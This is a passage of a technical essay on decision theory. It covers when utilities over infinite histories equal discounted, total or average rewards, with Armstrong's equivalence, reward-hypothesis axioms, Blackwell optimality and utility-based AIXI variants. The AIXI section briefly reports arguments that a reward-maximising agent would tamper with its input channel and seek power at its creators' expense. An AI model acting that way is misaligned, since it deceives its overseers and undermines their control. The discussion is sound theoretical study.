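3. In the sum r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(n−1)rₙ, the powers of γ cancel and so do all the intermediate values of m. Only m(hₙ) − m₀ remains.
4. The history chosen for hₙ shares its first n steps with h, so m(hₙ) is within δₙ of U(h). As n grows, the sum therefore converges to U(h) − m₀. The constant m₀ does not affect the ranking of policies.

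These rewards may grow without limit. Bounded rewards can express U if and only if there is a constant C such that δ_H ≤ Cγ^H for every H. If the inequality holds, then since m(hₜ) and m(hₜ₋₁) are the utilities of two histories that share their first t − 1 steps, the reward at step t is at most δₜ₋₁/γ^(t−1) in absolute value, which is at most C. Conversely, suppose rewards between −R and R express U. Two histories that share their first H steps then differ in utility by at most 2R(γ^H + γ^(H+1) + …), so the inequality holds with C = 2R/(1 − γ).

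For example, let a press at step t add 1/t² to U. All presses after step H together add less than 1/H, so U is continuous, but this bound shrinks more slowly than γ^H for any γ < 1. For a discounted sum with γ = 0.99 to equal U, the reward for a press would have to be about 0.02 at step 1,000, 130 at step 2,000 and more than a million at step 3,000.

Weights of 1/t² would solve the problem here, and suitable weights exist for every continuous U. We can choose steps t₁ < t₂ < t₃ < … such that δ at step t_k is at most 2^(−k), and give rewards only at these steps. The weighted reward at step t_(k+1) then changes the total by at most 2^(−k), so giving that step a weight of 2^(−k) keeps the reward itself between −1 and 1. These weights have a finite sum. A utility function is therefore continuous exactly when, apart from an added constant, it is a discounted sum of bounded rewards for some discount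 function.

In a 2025 call for applicants, the agent foundations research group Dovetail listed a possible project on when utilities and rewards are compatible. A comment on the call suggested that, for agents that respond to whole histories, assuming rewards is about the same as assuming a continuous utility. This is exactly right if general discount functions are allowed, but with a fixed γ it holds only when the influence of later events on utility shrinks fast enough.

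### Armstrong's partial equivalence

Stuart Armstrong's forum post *utility versus reward function partial equivalence* uses a similar construction but takes expected values instead of chosen histories. He fixes a reference policy and defines the reward at each step as the change in the expected utility of following that policy from then on, divided by a power of γ. His four theorems cover finite and infinite time:

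- **Finite time.** Every reward function has an equivalent utility function, and every utility function has an equivalent reward function. "Equivalent" means that maximising either leads to the same choices.
- **Infinite time, from rewards to utility.** Bounded rewards with a discount factor always give a bounded utility.
- **Infinite time, from utility to rewards.** The construction works if U "asymptotically ignores the future". This means that the expected utilities of any two policies after m steps differ by less than some f(m) that goes to 0.

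Continuity implies Armstrong's condition in every environment, but the condition is weaker. Suppose U is 1 if a coin lands heads infinitely often and 0 otherwise, and the agent cannot affect the coin. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the condition holds even though U is discontinuous. But under the weaker condition, the rewards depend on the agent's beliefs about its environment. Armstrong notes that the agent must also calculate its expected utilities exactly.

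The post warns that a bounded utility may need unbounded rewards. Its example is a discounted count of one action with factor β, which the agent must express with discount factor γ. By the criterion above, the rewards stay bounded exactly when β ≤ γ. (The post has this inequality the wrong way round.)

In Armstrong's counterexample, U is 1 if the agent always chooses action a and 0 if it ever chooses b. The reference policy always chooses b, so its expected utility is 0 after every prefix. All the rewards are therefore 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer a, even though always choosing a gives utility 1.

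This U is the same as "never press", and a different reference policy gives rewards that do express it. If the reference policy always chooses a, the expected utility of following it is 1 until the first b and 0 afterwards. The only nonzero reward is then a penalty of 1/γ^(t−1) for a first b at step t, which is exactly 1 after discounting. With γ = 0.99, the penalty at step 1,000 is about 23,000. No bounded rewards can express U, because it is discontinuous.

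A theorem of Ng and colleagues helps explain why the reference policy matters. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes it, extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged if they are differences of a "potential" between successive states. The rewards from two reference policies differ in this way. Over n steps, the differences add up to a constant plus the gap between the two policies' expected utilities after n steps. This gap goes to 0 if U asymptotically ignores the future, but in the counterexample it stays at 1 for as long as the agent chooses a.

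Armstrong also states that some bounded utilities have no corresponding reward function at all. The utility "press infinitely often", which is 1 on histories with infinitely many presses and 0 on all others, establishes this, although the counterexample does not. Suppose some rewards, however large, had discounted sums that converged to this utility on every history. Let the agent press until the running sum exceeds ⅔, which must happen because pressing for ever is worth 1. Then let it wait until the sum falls below ⅓, which must happen because waiting for ever from there is worth 0. If it alternates like this for ever, the running sum never converges, which contradicts the assumption.

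### Axioms for the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find which preferences make it true. They start from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which give every finite history a utility. One can then define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, but this reward may depend on everything that happened before. Making it Markov requires further axioms.

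Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, propose *memorylessness*, under which placing the same past before two gambles never changes their order. The utility of step t followed by history h then has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h),

with a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t), which may be larger than 1. To get a plain sum of rewards, they need a stronger axiom, *additivity*. It requires that replacing the past that two gambles share never changes their order, even when each gamble is only one part of a larger mixture. Every multiplier can then be 1.

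Bowling and colleagues instead add *temporal γ-indifference*, which requires that placing step t before two gambles multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. When γ(t) is 1, an agent facing a coin toss between two histories does not care which of them has an extra step t at the start. If one gamble is a history h and the other is the empty history, with utility 0, the axiom gives u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the equation above with r(t) = u(t) and m(t) = γ(t). The axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any nonnegative number, and to additivity if γ(t) is always 1.

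The extra axioms exclude some reasonable goals even in finite time. Suppose a designer wants the agent to take different actions in two states but does not care which action it takes in each. The best action in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first, so the goal violates temporal γ-indifference. Giving the agent a memory of its first action solves this problem.

Pitis takes as the objects of preference not histories but pairs of a starting state and a policy, and assumes that preferences over these pairs do not depend on the past. Four of his seven axioms are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and the other three are:

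- **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.** If two policies produce the same behaviour from a state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- **Dynamic consistency.** The agent ranks plans for the time after an action in the same way before and after it takes the action.
- **Horizon continuity.** If the agent follows policy A for n steps and then switches to policy B, the utility approaches that of following A for ever as n grows.

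The result is again a reward plus a multiplier on the expected utility of the rest, but the multiplier may depend on the state and action. Pitis illustrates the limits of a fixed discount factor with an agent that walks along a cliff forever, on one of three parallel paths. The agent can jump down to a lower path but not climb up. Staying on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100. If Markov rewards with γ = 0.9 are chosen to match the optimal policy's values, staying on the high path is worth −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which reverses their order. The order is also wrong for every other fixed γ.

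This is because, under a fixed γ, a permanent stay counts as a series of identical delays. If one step of delay on a path lowers utility by L compared with the best plan, staying there for ever must lower it by L/(1 − γ), even if the designer values that outcome differently. For any γ below 1, Pitis can still find rewards that reproduce the utilities of the best behaviour, but those rewards may rank worse policies wrongly.

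### What the axioms imply about infinite time

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh apply their axioms only to finite histories. They define the utility of an infinite history as the limit of the utilities of its prefixes, and they assume this limit exists when proving that some optimal policy needs no memory. To include infinite histories among the outcomes, they suggest adding the *sure-thing principle*, under which a gamble is at least as good as a given alternative if every possible outcome of the gamble is at least as good as that alternative. This principle concerns probabilities and does not make U continuous.

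Suppose that any sequence of steps is possible, that the limits exist, and that U is not constant. Then the equation for u implies that U is continuous exactly when every multiplier is below 1. If every multiplier is below 1, the tail bound from the start of this section applies, with the largest multiplier in place of γ. If some step t has a multiplier of 1 or more, take two histories with different utilities and place n copies of t before each. Their utilities stay at least as far apart as before, but both histories converge to "t for ever" as n grows, so U is discontinuous there.

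Temporal γ-indifference allows a multiplier of 1, so it does not exclude the problem cases. If waiting has reward 0 and multiplier 1, and pressing has reward 1 and multiplier 0, the result is the flat prize, "press at least once". Changing the reward for pressing to −1 gives the goal of avoiding a catastrophe forever. Preferences that satisfy all five axioms can therefore make perpetual deferral look harmless at every step, or depend on a leak too slow to notice. They can also leave an agent without a best policy, as in the earlier example of a single attempt at a target.

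Bowling and colleagues rank policies over infinite time using a version of the overtaking criterion, in which one policy is at least as good as another if, for every large enough n, its results over the first n steps are at least as good. This rule can conflict with the Archimedean axiom, which they impose on gambles over finite histories. Suppose each press earns 1 and γ = ½. Policy A presses only at the first step, policy B presses at every step except the first, and policy C never presses. After n steps, A has earned 1 and B has earned 1 − 2^(−(n−1)), so A ranks above B even though their infinite sums are equal. A policy that follows A with probability p and C otherwise has an expected reward of p, which B eventually overtakes whenever p is below 1. So no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

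This conflict is minor because it affects only policies whose infinite sums are equal. Still, the treatment of infinite time is an assumption separate from the five axioms. Abel and Ho, one of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper, call the rule "just one choice" and leave open what axioms goals should satisfy.

Horizon continuity comes closest to the continuity condition in the first section. It rules out the flat prize, because waiting n steps and then pressing is worth 1 for every n, while waiting forever is worth 0. It rules out "never press" for the opposite reason. But it constrains only the expected utilities of policies, so the discounted rewards along a history of probability zero may still diverge. Pitis also allows multipliers above 1, provided there is discounting in the long run. He argues that an agent need not evaluate impossible histories, such as a chess game in which the move e4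 is repeated forever.

Later papers restrict the multiplier further. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts temporal γ-indifference so that one discount factor applies to every step. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives rewards and a discount that depends on the state and action but never exceeds a fixed cap. It applies the independence axiom only to chance events in the environment, so an agent may value randomness in its own choices. In both cases, bounded rewards give a continuous utility if the discount factor or the cap is below 1.

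Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, drops the requirement that preferences ignore the past. For example, a person's taste for consumption may depend on habit or on earlier gains and losses. Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, make every common plan equally good, and remain equivalent after every common next step. The merged histories give the least memory the agent needs to evaluate its plans step by step. The rewards constructed from a continuous U may depend on the whole past, so merging histories in this way could make them more practical.

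His axioms include continuity over histories and plans together. But the model has a fixed last period, so the axiom limits the effect of small changes in the amount consumed, which can take any value in an interval, and not the effect of the distant future. The calculation also works backwards from a given utility at the end of the history, so it cannot start if the history is infinite.

### Training in finite episodes

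Much of current training uses finite episodes. In reinforcement learning, a language model typically writes an answer or works on a task up to a length limit, receives a score, and starts again. If the limit is T steps, the score depends only on the first T steps, so H = T satisfies the definition of continuity for every ε. The score is also bounded, because there are finitely many possible episodes. Even "press at least once" is continuous when it means "press at least once by step T".

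This argument needs a fixed limit on episode length. If an episode ends only when the agent presses the button, every successful episode is finite, but the agent can still wait forever. Pitis represents an episode as an infinite history whose final state repeats forever, and treats horizon continuity as obvious for undiscounted episodes, but it holds only if the episodes end no matter what the agent does.

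Because every score meets the conditions, meeting them reveals nothing about what the trained system would prefer over unlimited time. Suppose T is 1,000 and the score is 1 if the agent has pressed the button. Each of these utilities agrees with the score on every episode, if no presses occur after the episode ends:

- 1 if the agent presses within the first 1,000 steps, which is continuous.
- 1 if it presses at least once, which is only lower semicontinuous.
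- 1 if it presses at least once but only finitely often, which is neither upper nor lower semicontinuous.

These utilities all fit the scores equally well. If the system later runs without a limit, its behaviour will depend on how it generalises, and it may not have consistent preferences over infinite histories.

Bowling and colleagues propose axioms that would fill the gap, because comparisons between histories of one and two steps would determine the ranking of all longer ones. They also give an efficient algorithm that builds the rewards and discounts from short comparisons. But this approach assumes that the axioms also hold for histories far longer than anyone has tested, and a small error in a multiplier can change whether the utility is continuous. If each step of waiting has a multiplier of either 1 or 0.999999, a first press at step 1,000 is worth either 1 or about 0.999, a difference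 that a human judge would hardly notice. Over unlimited time, the utility is continuous with the second multiplier but not with the first.

### How much discounting costs

Discounting stops perpetual deferral by reducing the value of a given prize with each step of delay, just as a 1 − γ chance of the button breaking at each step would. With the growing prize and γ = 0.99, the agent presses at step 10 or 11 and receives about 0.9.

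In both button problems, an agent that discounts can serve a person who does not discount. With the flat prize, the agent presses at once, which is also optimal for that person. With the growing prize, a value of 1 is unattainable, but the agent can get as close to it as the person likes if γ is close enough to 1. The discount factor works as a tie-breaker in the first problem and a stopping rule in the second, and its exact value matters little.

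The results are much worse when important events come so late that the discount gives them little weight. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent must choose between two futures. In the first, it receives 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a return of 0.99. In the second, it receives 1 at each of the first 459 steps, which is less than eight minutes if a step lasts a second, and 0 ever after, for a return of about 0.9901. The agent chooses the second, giving up endless reward after step 459 to gain reward at the first step.

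Raising γ only postpones this trade, as it did with the forest. The right γ also depends on how long a step lasts. Other weights with a finite sum can stay equal for the first trillion steps, which avoids most of the impatience, but everything after some late enough date must still get almost no weight. That is acceptable for a task that will be finished long before then, but it is a serious drawback for people who care whether civilisation ever ends.

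Rewards could still express a bonus for endless life if they were allowed to grow over time. The agent would receive the whole bonus at the first step and lose it if it ever died. To cancel the discount, the penalty for dying would have to grow by a factor of 1/γ per step, which for γ = 0.99 is about a hundredfold every 459 steps.

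## Total and average reward without discounting

A designer who wants late steps to count as much as early ones can drop the discount factor and either add up all the rewards or take their long-run average. The total may still satisfy part of continuity, depending on the signs of the rewards, but the average satisfies almost none of it.

### Totals of gains and totals of losses

Suppose no reward is negative. The sum of the first n rewards depends only on the first n steps, so it is a continuous function of the history. The total is the supremum of these partial sums, so it is lower semicontinuous. If a history's total exceeds y, one of its partial sums does too, and so does the total of every history that shares those steps. If no reward is positive, the total is the infimum of the partial sums and is upper semicontinuous.

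The converse also holds. Let U be any lower semicontinuous utility, let m(p) be the infimum of U over histories that begin with the prefix p, and let m₀ be its infimum over all histories. At step t of a history h, give the agent the reward m(hₜ) − m(hₜ₋₁), where hₜ is the first t steps of h. These rewards are never negative, because extending a prefix can only rule out histories. The first n of them add up to m(hₙ) − m₀, which converges to U(h) − m₀ by lower semicontinuity. Up to an added constant, the lower semicontinuous utilities are therefore exactly the finite totals of non-negative rewards. Replacing infima with suprema shows that every upper semicontinuous utility is, again up to a constant, a total of non-positive rewards. For example, the first press earns a reward of 1 under "press at least once" and −1 under "never press", and every other reward is 0.

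Dynamic programming, which computes policies from equations that link the value of each state to the values of its successors, has long treated the two cases separately. Ralph Strauch analysed *negative* dynamic programming, with non-positive rewards, in 1966, and David Blackwell analysed *positive* dynamic programming in 1967. Let V(i) be the highest expected total attainable from state i. It satisfies the *optimality equation*

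V(i) = max over actions a of [R(i, a) + Σⱼ P(j | i, a) V(j)],

where R is the reward and P gives the probability of each next state. Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, gives short proofs of the main results:

- **Negative case.** A policy is optimal if it always picks an action that attains the maximum in this equation.
- **Positive case.** A policy is optimal if and only if its own expected total satisfies the equation.

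The theorem on value-preserving policies holds in the negative case but can fail in the positive case, while the test against one's own future choices holds in the positive case but can fail in the negative case. Strauch's counterexample for the positive case is the growing prize, in which the agent in state i can either take a final payment of 1 − 1/i or move to state i + 1 for free. Ross's counterexample for the negative case is the earlier policy of always pressing under "never press", which passes the test because refraining once gains nothing. This failure depends on a tie. Ross proves that with finitely many states and actions, a policy in the negative case is optimal if its action in every state is strictly better than trying any other action once and then returning to the policy.

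A negative problem with finitely many actions always has a best policy, even with infinitely many states, because some action attains the maximum. With infinitely many actions there may be no best policy, for instance if the agent must pick a positive whole number n and receives a reward of −1/n. *Optimality structured policies countable stage decision processes ii* extends both results from expected sums to other criteria, including maximin and risk-sensitive ones.

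Ross applies the positive result to a gambler who wants to reach a fortune of N before going broke. Each bet wins with probability p, and reaching N pays 1, so the expected total is the probability of success. To prove that a strategy is optimal, it is enough to check that changing a single bet would never improve it. Betting one unit at a time is therefore optimal when p is at least ½. If p is 0.6, a gambler with 5 units and a target of 10 succeeds with probability 0.88 by betting one unit at a time and 0.6 by staking everything. If p is 0.4, these probabilities are 0.12 and 0.4. Dubins and Savage had proved that bold play is optimal for every p up to ½.

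### When the signs are mixed

If rewards can be positive or negative, the total may not exist. With rewards 1, −1, 1, −1, …, the partial sums alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Even without negative rewards, the total may be infinite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 1 at every millionth step have the same infinite total.

Hordijk (1975), in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, avoids both problems by assuming that the expected sum of the rewards' absolute values is finite under every policy. A policy is then optimal exactly when it is thrifty and equalizing, in Dubins and Savage's sense. The assumption does not restore semicontinuity, however. Suppose the first press gives a reward of 1, the second gives −2 and later ones give 0. The total is then 0 for no presses, 1 for exactly one and −1 for more. As a single press is delayed forever, the total drops from 1 to 0 in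 the limit, as with the flat prize. The total also jumps up from −1 to 1 at every history with exactly one press, because each is a limit of histories whose second press comes ever later.

Hordijk nevertheless proves that, under this assumption, an environment with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is *stationary*, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state. This can fail with infinitely many actions, as a simplified version of his counterexample shows. The agent chooses a number b from 0 to ½. It then wins 2 with probability b, wins 1 with probability b², and otherwise stays where it is and chooses again. Always choosing the same positive b gives an expected total of (2 + b)/(1 + b). This is 1.99 for b = 0.01 and approaches 2 as b shrinks, but b = 0 yields nothing. No policy is optimal, even though the environment has only three states and the probabilities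 change continuously with b.

### The long-run average

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, recount that Ronald Howard turned to average reward in 1960 because total reward may be infinite. If the running average has no limit, we can use its lim inf instead. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average is then always defined and bounded.

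It is also discontinuous at every history, unless it is constant. Suppose each observation reports the reward for that step. Take any history h, and choose a history g with a different average. Let gₙ follow h for n steps and g from step n + 1 on. Finitely many rewards do not affect an average, so every gₙ has the same average as g. But the histories gₙ converge to h, so the average is discontinuous at h. Since g could be any history, the average is upper semicontinuous only at histories where it takes its largest value, and lower semicontinuous only where it takes its smallest.

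A particular environment may allow only some of these histories. Suppose an agent receives 0 per step until it irrevocably switches to receiving 1 per step. If it switches at step s, its average after n steps is (n − s + 1)/n, which tends to 1 for every s. Switching at step one trillion is therefore optimal, even though the agent misses the reward at every earlier step. If it never switches, its average is 0. The average therefore agrees with the flat prize in this environment, and a value-preserving agent can postpone the switch forever and end with 0.

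Researchers often take the limit after the expectation. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) uses the lim inf of the expected average reward, which can differ from the expected lim inf. Take the stream from the earlier table that pays 1 in period 1, 0 in periods 2–10, 1 in periods 11–100 and so on, and the same stream with 0 and 1 exchanged. The average reward of each has a lim inf of 1/11. If a fair coin decides between them, the expected reward is ½ at every step, so the gamble scores ½. A gamble between two equally good streams is then much better than either, which violates the independence axiom, so no utility function on histories can represent this version of the criterion.

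### Why finite environments still have a best policy

In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy has the highest average reward, even though the average is discontinuous everywhere. The proof approaches the average through discounted returns:

1. For each discount factor γ below 1, some deterministic stationary policy is best from every starting state. With k actions and n states there are only kⁿ such policies.
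2. The discounted value of each one is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios either agree everywhere or cross finitely often. Above some γ* the order therefore stops changing, and a single policy is best for every γ between γ* and 1.
3. As γ approaches 1, the policy's discounted return, scaled by 1 − γ, converges to its average reward. For any other policy, the lim inf of the average cannot exceed the lim inf of the scaled return. No policy therefore has a higher average.

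Continuity is thus sufficient but not necessary for a best policy to exist. One exists here because the finite environment leaves only finitely many candidates to compare.

The argument fails with infinitely many states. Suppose an agent that switches at step t earns 1 − 1/t per step for ever after. The state must record t, so there are infinitely many states. The averages are those of the growing prize, so no policy is best. In other environments a best policy exists but is not stationary. For example, suppose an agent in state i can either stay and earn 1 − 1/i or climb to state i + 1 and earn nothing. A deterministic stationary policy either stops climbing at some state, with an average below 1, or climbs for ever and earns 0. An agent that stays i times in each state i before climbing has an average of 1. Randomising between staying and climbing also works here, but *An Example in Denumerable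 Decision Processes* (Fisher and Ross, 1968) gives a process in which an optimal non-stationary rule beats every stationary one.

Infinitely many actions cause the same problem. If Hordijk's two prizes pay 2 or 1 at every later step instead of once, the agent's expected average is again (2 + b)/(1 + b), and no policy is best. *Average-Cost MDPs with Infinite State and Action Sets* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Paliichuk, 2024) lists conditions that prevent this. With finitely many states and a compact set of actions, it is enough that the agent can get from any state to any other. With infinitely many states, Schäl's condition requires that, for each state, the gap between the best discounted cost from that state and the lowest from any state stays bounded as γ approaches 1. Feinberg and colleagues require only that, for some sequence of discount factors approaching 1, the gap does not go to infinity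 in any state. Both versions also assume that costs and transitions behave continuously.

The stream with reward 1 − 1/t fails even the weaker condition. Compared with an agent already on a stream with reward nearly 1, an agent that has not yet switched loses a total of about s by waiting s steps, and then 1/s per step over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The total loss is smallest when s is about 1/√(1 − γ), which leaves a gap of about 2/√(1 − γ). This gap is about 200 for γ = 0.9999 and 2,000 for γ = 0.999999, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

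*On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) uses continuity in the policy instead of in the history. If the set of policies is compact and the average varies continuously with the policy, a best stationary policy exists, even if the average is discontinuous on histories. The switching problem also lacks continuity in the policy, since switching with probability p per step gives an average of 1 for every positive p and 0 for p = 0. It still has a best policy because the average jumps down at p = 0.

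### Making delay count again

One repair is to break ties in the average by comparing bias. The *bias* of a policy is roughly the sum of the differences between its expected rewards and its long-run average. A policy is *bias optimal* if it has the highest bias among the policies with the highest average. In the example, an agent that switches at step s earns 0 for s − 1 steps and then 1 per step, so its average is 1 and its bias is −(s − 1). Only switching at once is bias optimal, because each step of delay lowers the bias by 1.

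Blackwell proposed another repair in 1962. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is best for every discount factor between some γ* and 1, as in step 2 of the proof above. In the switching problem, the discounted sum is

γ^(s−1)/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ) − (s − 1) + terms that vanish as γ approaches 1.

The average is the coefficient of 1/(1 − γ), and the bias is the next term. For every γ between 0 and 1, the sum is largest at s = 1, so switching at once is Blackwell optimal.

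Blackwell optimality is stricter than bias optimality. Suppose one agent earns a reward of 2 at the first step, another earns 1 at each of the first two steps, and both earn 0 afterwards. They have the same average, total and bias, but their discounted sums are 2 and 1 + γ, so only the first is Blackwell optimal. Arthur Veinott showed in 1969 that comparing enough terms of the expansion in order gives exactly the Blackwell optimal policies. Dewanto and Gallagher recommend these finer criteria for tasks that end, because the average reward is then 0 whatever the agent does.

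The ranking uses the bias only to break ties in the average, so it violates the Archimedean axiom. No gamble between switching at once and never switching is exactly as good as switching one step late. The agent will also accept any finite delay for any increase in the average, however small.

Neither repair helps when no policy has the highest average. With the stream that gives 1 − 1/t, the best time to switch is step 10 or 11 for γ = 0.99, as with the growing prize, but step 100 or 101 for γ = 0.9999. The best time keeps getting later as γ rises, so no policy is best for all γ close to 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) ties the existence of Blackwell optimal policies to finite state spaces, whether or not the agent is risk-averse. With infinitely many states, there are counterexamples unless one adds assumptions about how thoroughly the process mixes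 its states.

A designer could try to obtain a Blackwell optimal policy by training with a large enough γ, but the threshold depends on the environment. Suppose an agent can have 1 per step for K steps and nothing afterwards, or ½ per step forever. It prefers the endless stream exactly when γ is above 2^(−1/K), which is about 0.9931 for K = 100 and 0.9999993 for K = 1,000,000. The threshold rises towards 1 as K grows, so no single γ is large enough for every K. Dewanto and Gallagher add that a higher γ slows learning, and that rounding errors make a γ too close to 1 behave like the average or the bias alone, so the ties return.

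### Average reward for long-lived agents

Some researchers prefer the average because it ignores temporary losses. Kumar and colleagues define continual learning as maximising average reward with limited computing power. They argue that an agent that never stops learning should aim to do well over very long horizons. Under this objective, forgetting something is harmless if it never becomes useful again, so an agent with limited memory need not retain everything.

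Kumar and colleagues also admit that average reward can fail to distinguish fast learners from slow ones. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses one of two coins of unknown bias and earns 1 for heads. A fast learner and an extremely slow one both eventually settle on the better coin, so both have the highest possible average. They reply that such an environment is degenerate for their purposes, because the agent eventually has nothing left to learn. In their modified version, new coins replace the old ones at random times, so slow learning reduces reward after every replacement. If a slow learner loses 0.2 per step for 10 steps after each replacement, and replacements come every 100 steps on average, its average falls by about 0.02.

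This reply works for recurring losses but not for a single irreversible act, such as the switch, which the agent can still delay for any finite time without penalty.

### Pairwise preferences over long horizons

People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to score each one, but their comparisons may form a cycle, which no reward function can express. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues extend the average criterion to such preferences in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026). They note that conversations with language models have no fixed last step, which is one reason to study infinite horizons.

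In a *Markov decision contest*, a number M(z, z′) measures how strongly a person prefers one state-action pair z to another, z′, with M(z, z′) = −M(z′, z). Each policy has an *occupancy measure*, the long-run share of time it spends on each pair. To compare two policies, one draws a pair from each occupancy measure and takes the expected value of M. A policy is optimal if this value is at least 0 against every other policy whose long-run shares exist.

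In one task, a simulated walker can be high, fast or stable. High beats fast, fast beats stable, and stable beats high. Any walker that favours one feature loses to a walker that favours whichever feature beats it, so the optimal policy spends a third of its time on each feature.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal stationary policy exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the transition probabilities are *unichain*, meaning that under every deterministic stationary policy, the process ends up in a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. The possible occupancy measures then form a compact, convex set, and stationary policies attain all of them. Choosing a policy becomes a game in which two players choose from this same set, so there is a strategy that never loses on average. A linear program finds it in polynomial time.

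Their learning algorithm also requires the process to be *aperiodic*, which rules out states that can recur only at multiples of some fixed interval. After K rounds, its distance from the optimum is at most a constant times √(log k / K), where k is the number of actions. In experiments with episodes of up to 2,048 steps, one version learned significantly more efficiently than an earlier pairwise method on 7 of 11 standard robot-control tasks and less efficiently on one. It also did better on both tasks with cyclic preferences.

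The unichain condition excludes the hardest cases. The switching problem violates it because an agent that always waits stays in the waiting state forever, while one that has switched stays on the reward stream. A problem with a permanent catastrophe satisfies it only if every deterministic stationary policy eventually leads to the catastrophe, in which case these policies all have the same long-run average reward. The theorem therefore does not cover problems in which an agent can avoid an irreversible mistake.

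Colaço Carr and colleagues mention that adding a small probability ε of returning to the start at every step is a simple way to meet both conditions. In the switching problem with ε = 0.01, an agent that switches at once then averages 1, one that switches with probability 0.01 per step averages about 0.5, and one that never switches averages 0. Delay lowers the average again because it recurs after every restart. But for a stationary policy and ordinary rewards, the average with restarts is exactly the discounted return of the original problem with γ = 1 − ε. Each run lasts t more steps with probability (1 − ε)^t, so restarts reduce the weight of later rewards by the same factor and, like discounting, give the distant future almost no weight.

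## A universal agent with an arbitrary utility function

An agent in the real world cannot count on an environment with finitely many states, or on one that restarts. *AIXI*, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, assumes only that some program could generate its environment. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it, AIXI maximises expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. No program can implement it exactly. Its beliefs are the mixture

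ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν,

where the sum runs over environments ν, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment that needs ten more bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Each observation then shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it. Because AIXI assumes so little about the world, any guarantee that it has a best policy must come from its utility function.

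### From rewards to utilities

AIXI reads its rewards from its observations. Alex Mennen argues in his 2012 post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* that such an agent would, if it could, tamper with its input channel to observe good things instead of bringing them about. An earlier variant, which Mennen credits to a forum member called Anja, replaced the sum of rewards with a utility for the whole sequence of actions and observations, but that utility still depends only on what the agent does and sees.

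Mennen's own proposal is a utility U(q, y), where q is the program that runs the world and y is the sequence of the agent's actions. Together these determine everything that happens, including events the agent never observes. The designer then has the hard task of writing a U that assigns high utility to good outcomes inside an arbitrary program.

With an endless lifetime, Mennen's agent always picks an action that keeps the highest attainable expected utility within reach. It therefore waits for ever under the growing prize, which is Mennen's own example. To prevent this, Mennen assumes that U is bounded and that, for each program q, U(q, y) is a continuous function of y. The proof that the agent then attains the supremum goes as follows:

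1. The agent's policy is the limit of a sequence of policies p₁, p₂, p₃, … whose expected utilities approach the supremum.
2. Within any one program, the actions under pₙ converge to the agent's own actions, so by continuity the utilities converge too. Some programs may need a much larger n than others.
3. The weights of all programs have a finite sum. For large n, the programs whose utilities are still more than ε/2 from their limits therefore have very little total weight, and because U is bounded, they change the expected utility by less than ε/2.
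4. The expected utility of pₙ therefore converges to that of the agent's policy, which must equal the supremum.

Boundedness is a separate assumption here because there are infinitely many programs, and continuity within each one does not limit how much utilities differ between them. Continuity within each program is in one respect weaker than continuity over histories, because it limits only the effect of the agent's own late actions. If the agent cannot influence some late event in a world, U may depend on that event in any way. But the condition must hold in every program, including those where the agent can end civilisation at any step by pressing a button, so a fixed bonus for a civilisation that never ends still violates it.

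### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Wyeth and Hutter return to utilities over histories, partly because of the argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it, so designers may want to specify the goal directly. Since Wyeth and Hutter's U depends only on actions and observations, Mennen's objection to Anja's variant also applies to it.

The main difficulty in giving AIXI an arbitrary utility function is that some of its hypotheses predict only a finite prefix of a history. Each hypothesis is a program that reads the agent's actions and outputs observations, and it may use random bits. The program may start a calculation that never finishes, in which case it outputs no further observations. The designer cannot simply remove these programs, because no algorithm can identify them all.

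The probabilities of a prefix's continuations can therefore add up to less than the probability of the prefix itself. Suppose a hypothesis assigns probability 0.4 to some prefix. After the agent's next action, it assigns 0.1 to the prefix followed by observation 0, and 0.2 to the prefix followed by observation 1. If there are no other possible observations, 0.1 is missing. A distribution that may lose probability in this way is a *semimeasure*, and the missing amount is its *semimeasure loss*.

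### Missing probability as death

One can interpret the hypothesis literally, as meaning that the history ends after the prefix with probability 0.1. Many authors equate such an ending with the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite histories fits this interpretation, and it gives each finite history a probability equal to the loss at that history.

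The utility function must then give values to finite histories too. The standard choice is the sum of discounted rewards received before the end, which treats death as a reward of 0 for ever. This makes the agent's behaviour depend on the zero point of the reward scale, as Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment illustrates. At each step, the agent chooses action 1 or action 2, and its reward equals the action's number. Action 2 ends the history with probability ½ before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t have weight 2^(−t).

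- Always choosing action 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.
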